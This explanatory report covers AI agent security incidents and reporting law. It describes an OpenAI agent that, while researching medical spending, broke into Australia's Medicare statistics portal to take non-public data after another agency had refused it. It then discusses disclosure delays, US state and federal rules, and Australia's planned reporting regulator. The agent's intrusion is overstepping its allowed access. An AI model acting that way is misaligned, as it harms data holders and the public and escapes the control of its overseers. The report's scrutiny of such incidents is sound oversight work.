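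The Medicare breach happened while an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

OpenAI discovered the breach only when it searched back through "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It then waited four weeks before sending an email about a "security vulnerability" to an inbox for tips from the public. Officials first looked at the email nearly 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office didn't hear about the breach for nine days. OpenAI caused most of the delay, but the government also had no quick way to pass on such a warning.

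Federal rules require companies to report serious robotaxi crashes within five days. If OpenAI and Anthropic had told those affected within five days of finding each incident, the Medicare delay would have fallen only from 83 days to 59, and the Philadelphia delay from 81 to 77. Most of the delay occurred because the AI developers didn't know what their agents had done, whereas Cruise knew within hours what its car had done. A reporting deadline would therefore help much more if the law also required companies to monitor their agents.

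### Which laws require reports or audits?

Some American states require AI developers to report safety incidents, but no federal law does, according to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a commentary in the Slovenian newspaper Delo. State laws can still miss a major incident. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* noted that, according to California officials, the Hugging Face attack fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the European Union, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation.

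After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told AI companies on 9 October that they had to report and remedy such incidents, according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). The statement named no penalties, and the task force isn't a regulator. It has since been designing a reporting process.

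In November the task force instead urged agencies to encourage reporting by limiting companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months, according to Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, which relayed a Bloomberg report. Companies might then report near misses they would otherwise hide. But the protection should depend on prompt reporting, or a company that waits for months will benefit as much as one that reports the same day.

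Audits are still mostly voluntary in the United States. The companies that signed a White House accord in September have promised to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, and a committee that will review their compliance is due to meet by 31 January 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). A bipartisan bill described by Rep. Lieu's office would require security audits by independent auditors accredited by the Department of Commerce. Wiblin thinks mandatory incident reporting might win large majorities in both parties (*A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*), but Congress would need 67 senators and 290 representatives to override a presidential veto.

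Australia has promised to go further. On 10 November its prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the government would make AI companies report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents, and would create a regulator able to impose significant penalties. The government plans to introduce the bill in 2027, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. OpenAI and Anthropic had told parliament that they would welcome a reporting law, and acknowledged that they currently decide for themselves whether to notify.

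The promise is firmer than the recommendation behind it, which was for the government to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The bill will also have to specify when the time limit starts. If it starts only when a company discovers an incident, OpenAI could take 54 days to find another breach like the Medicare one and still report it on time.
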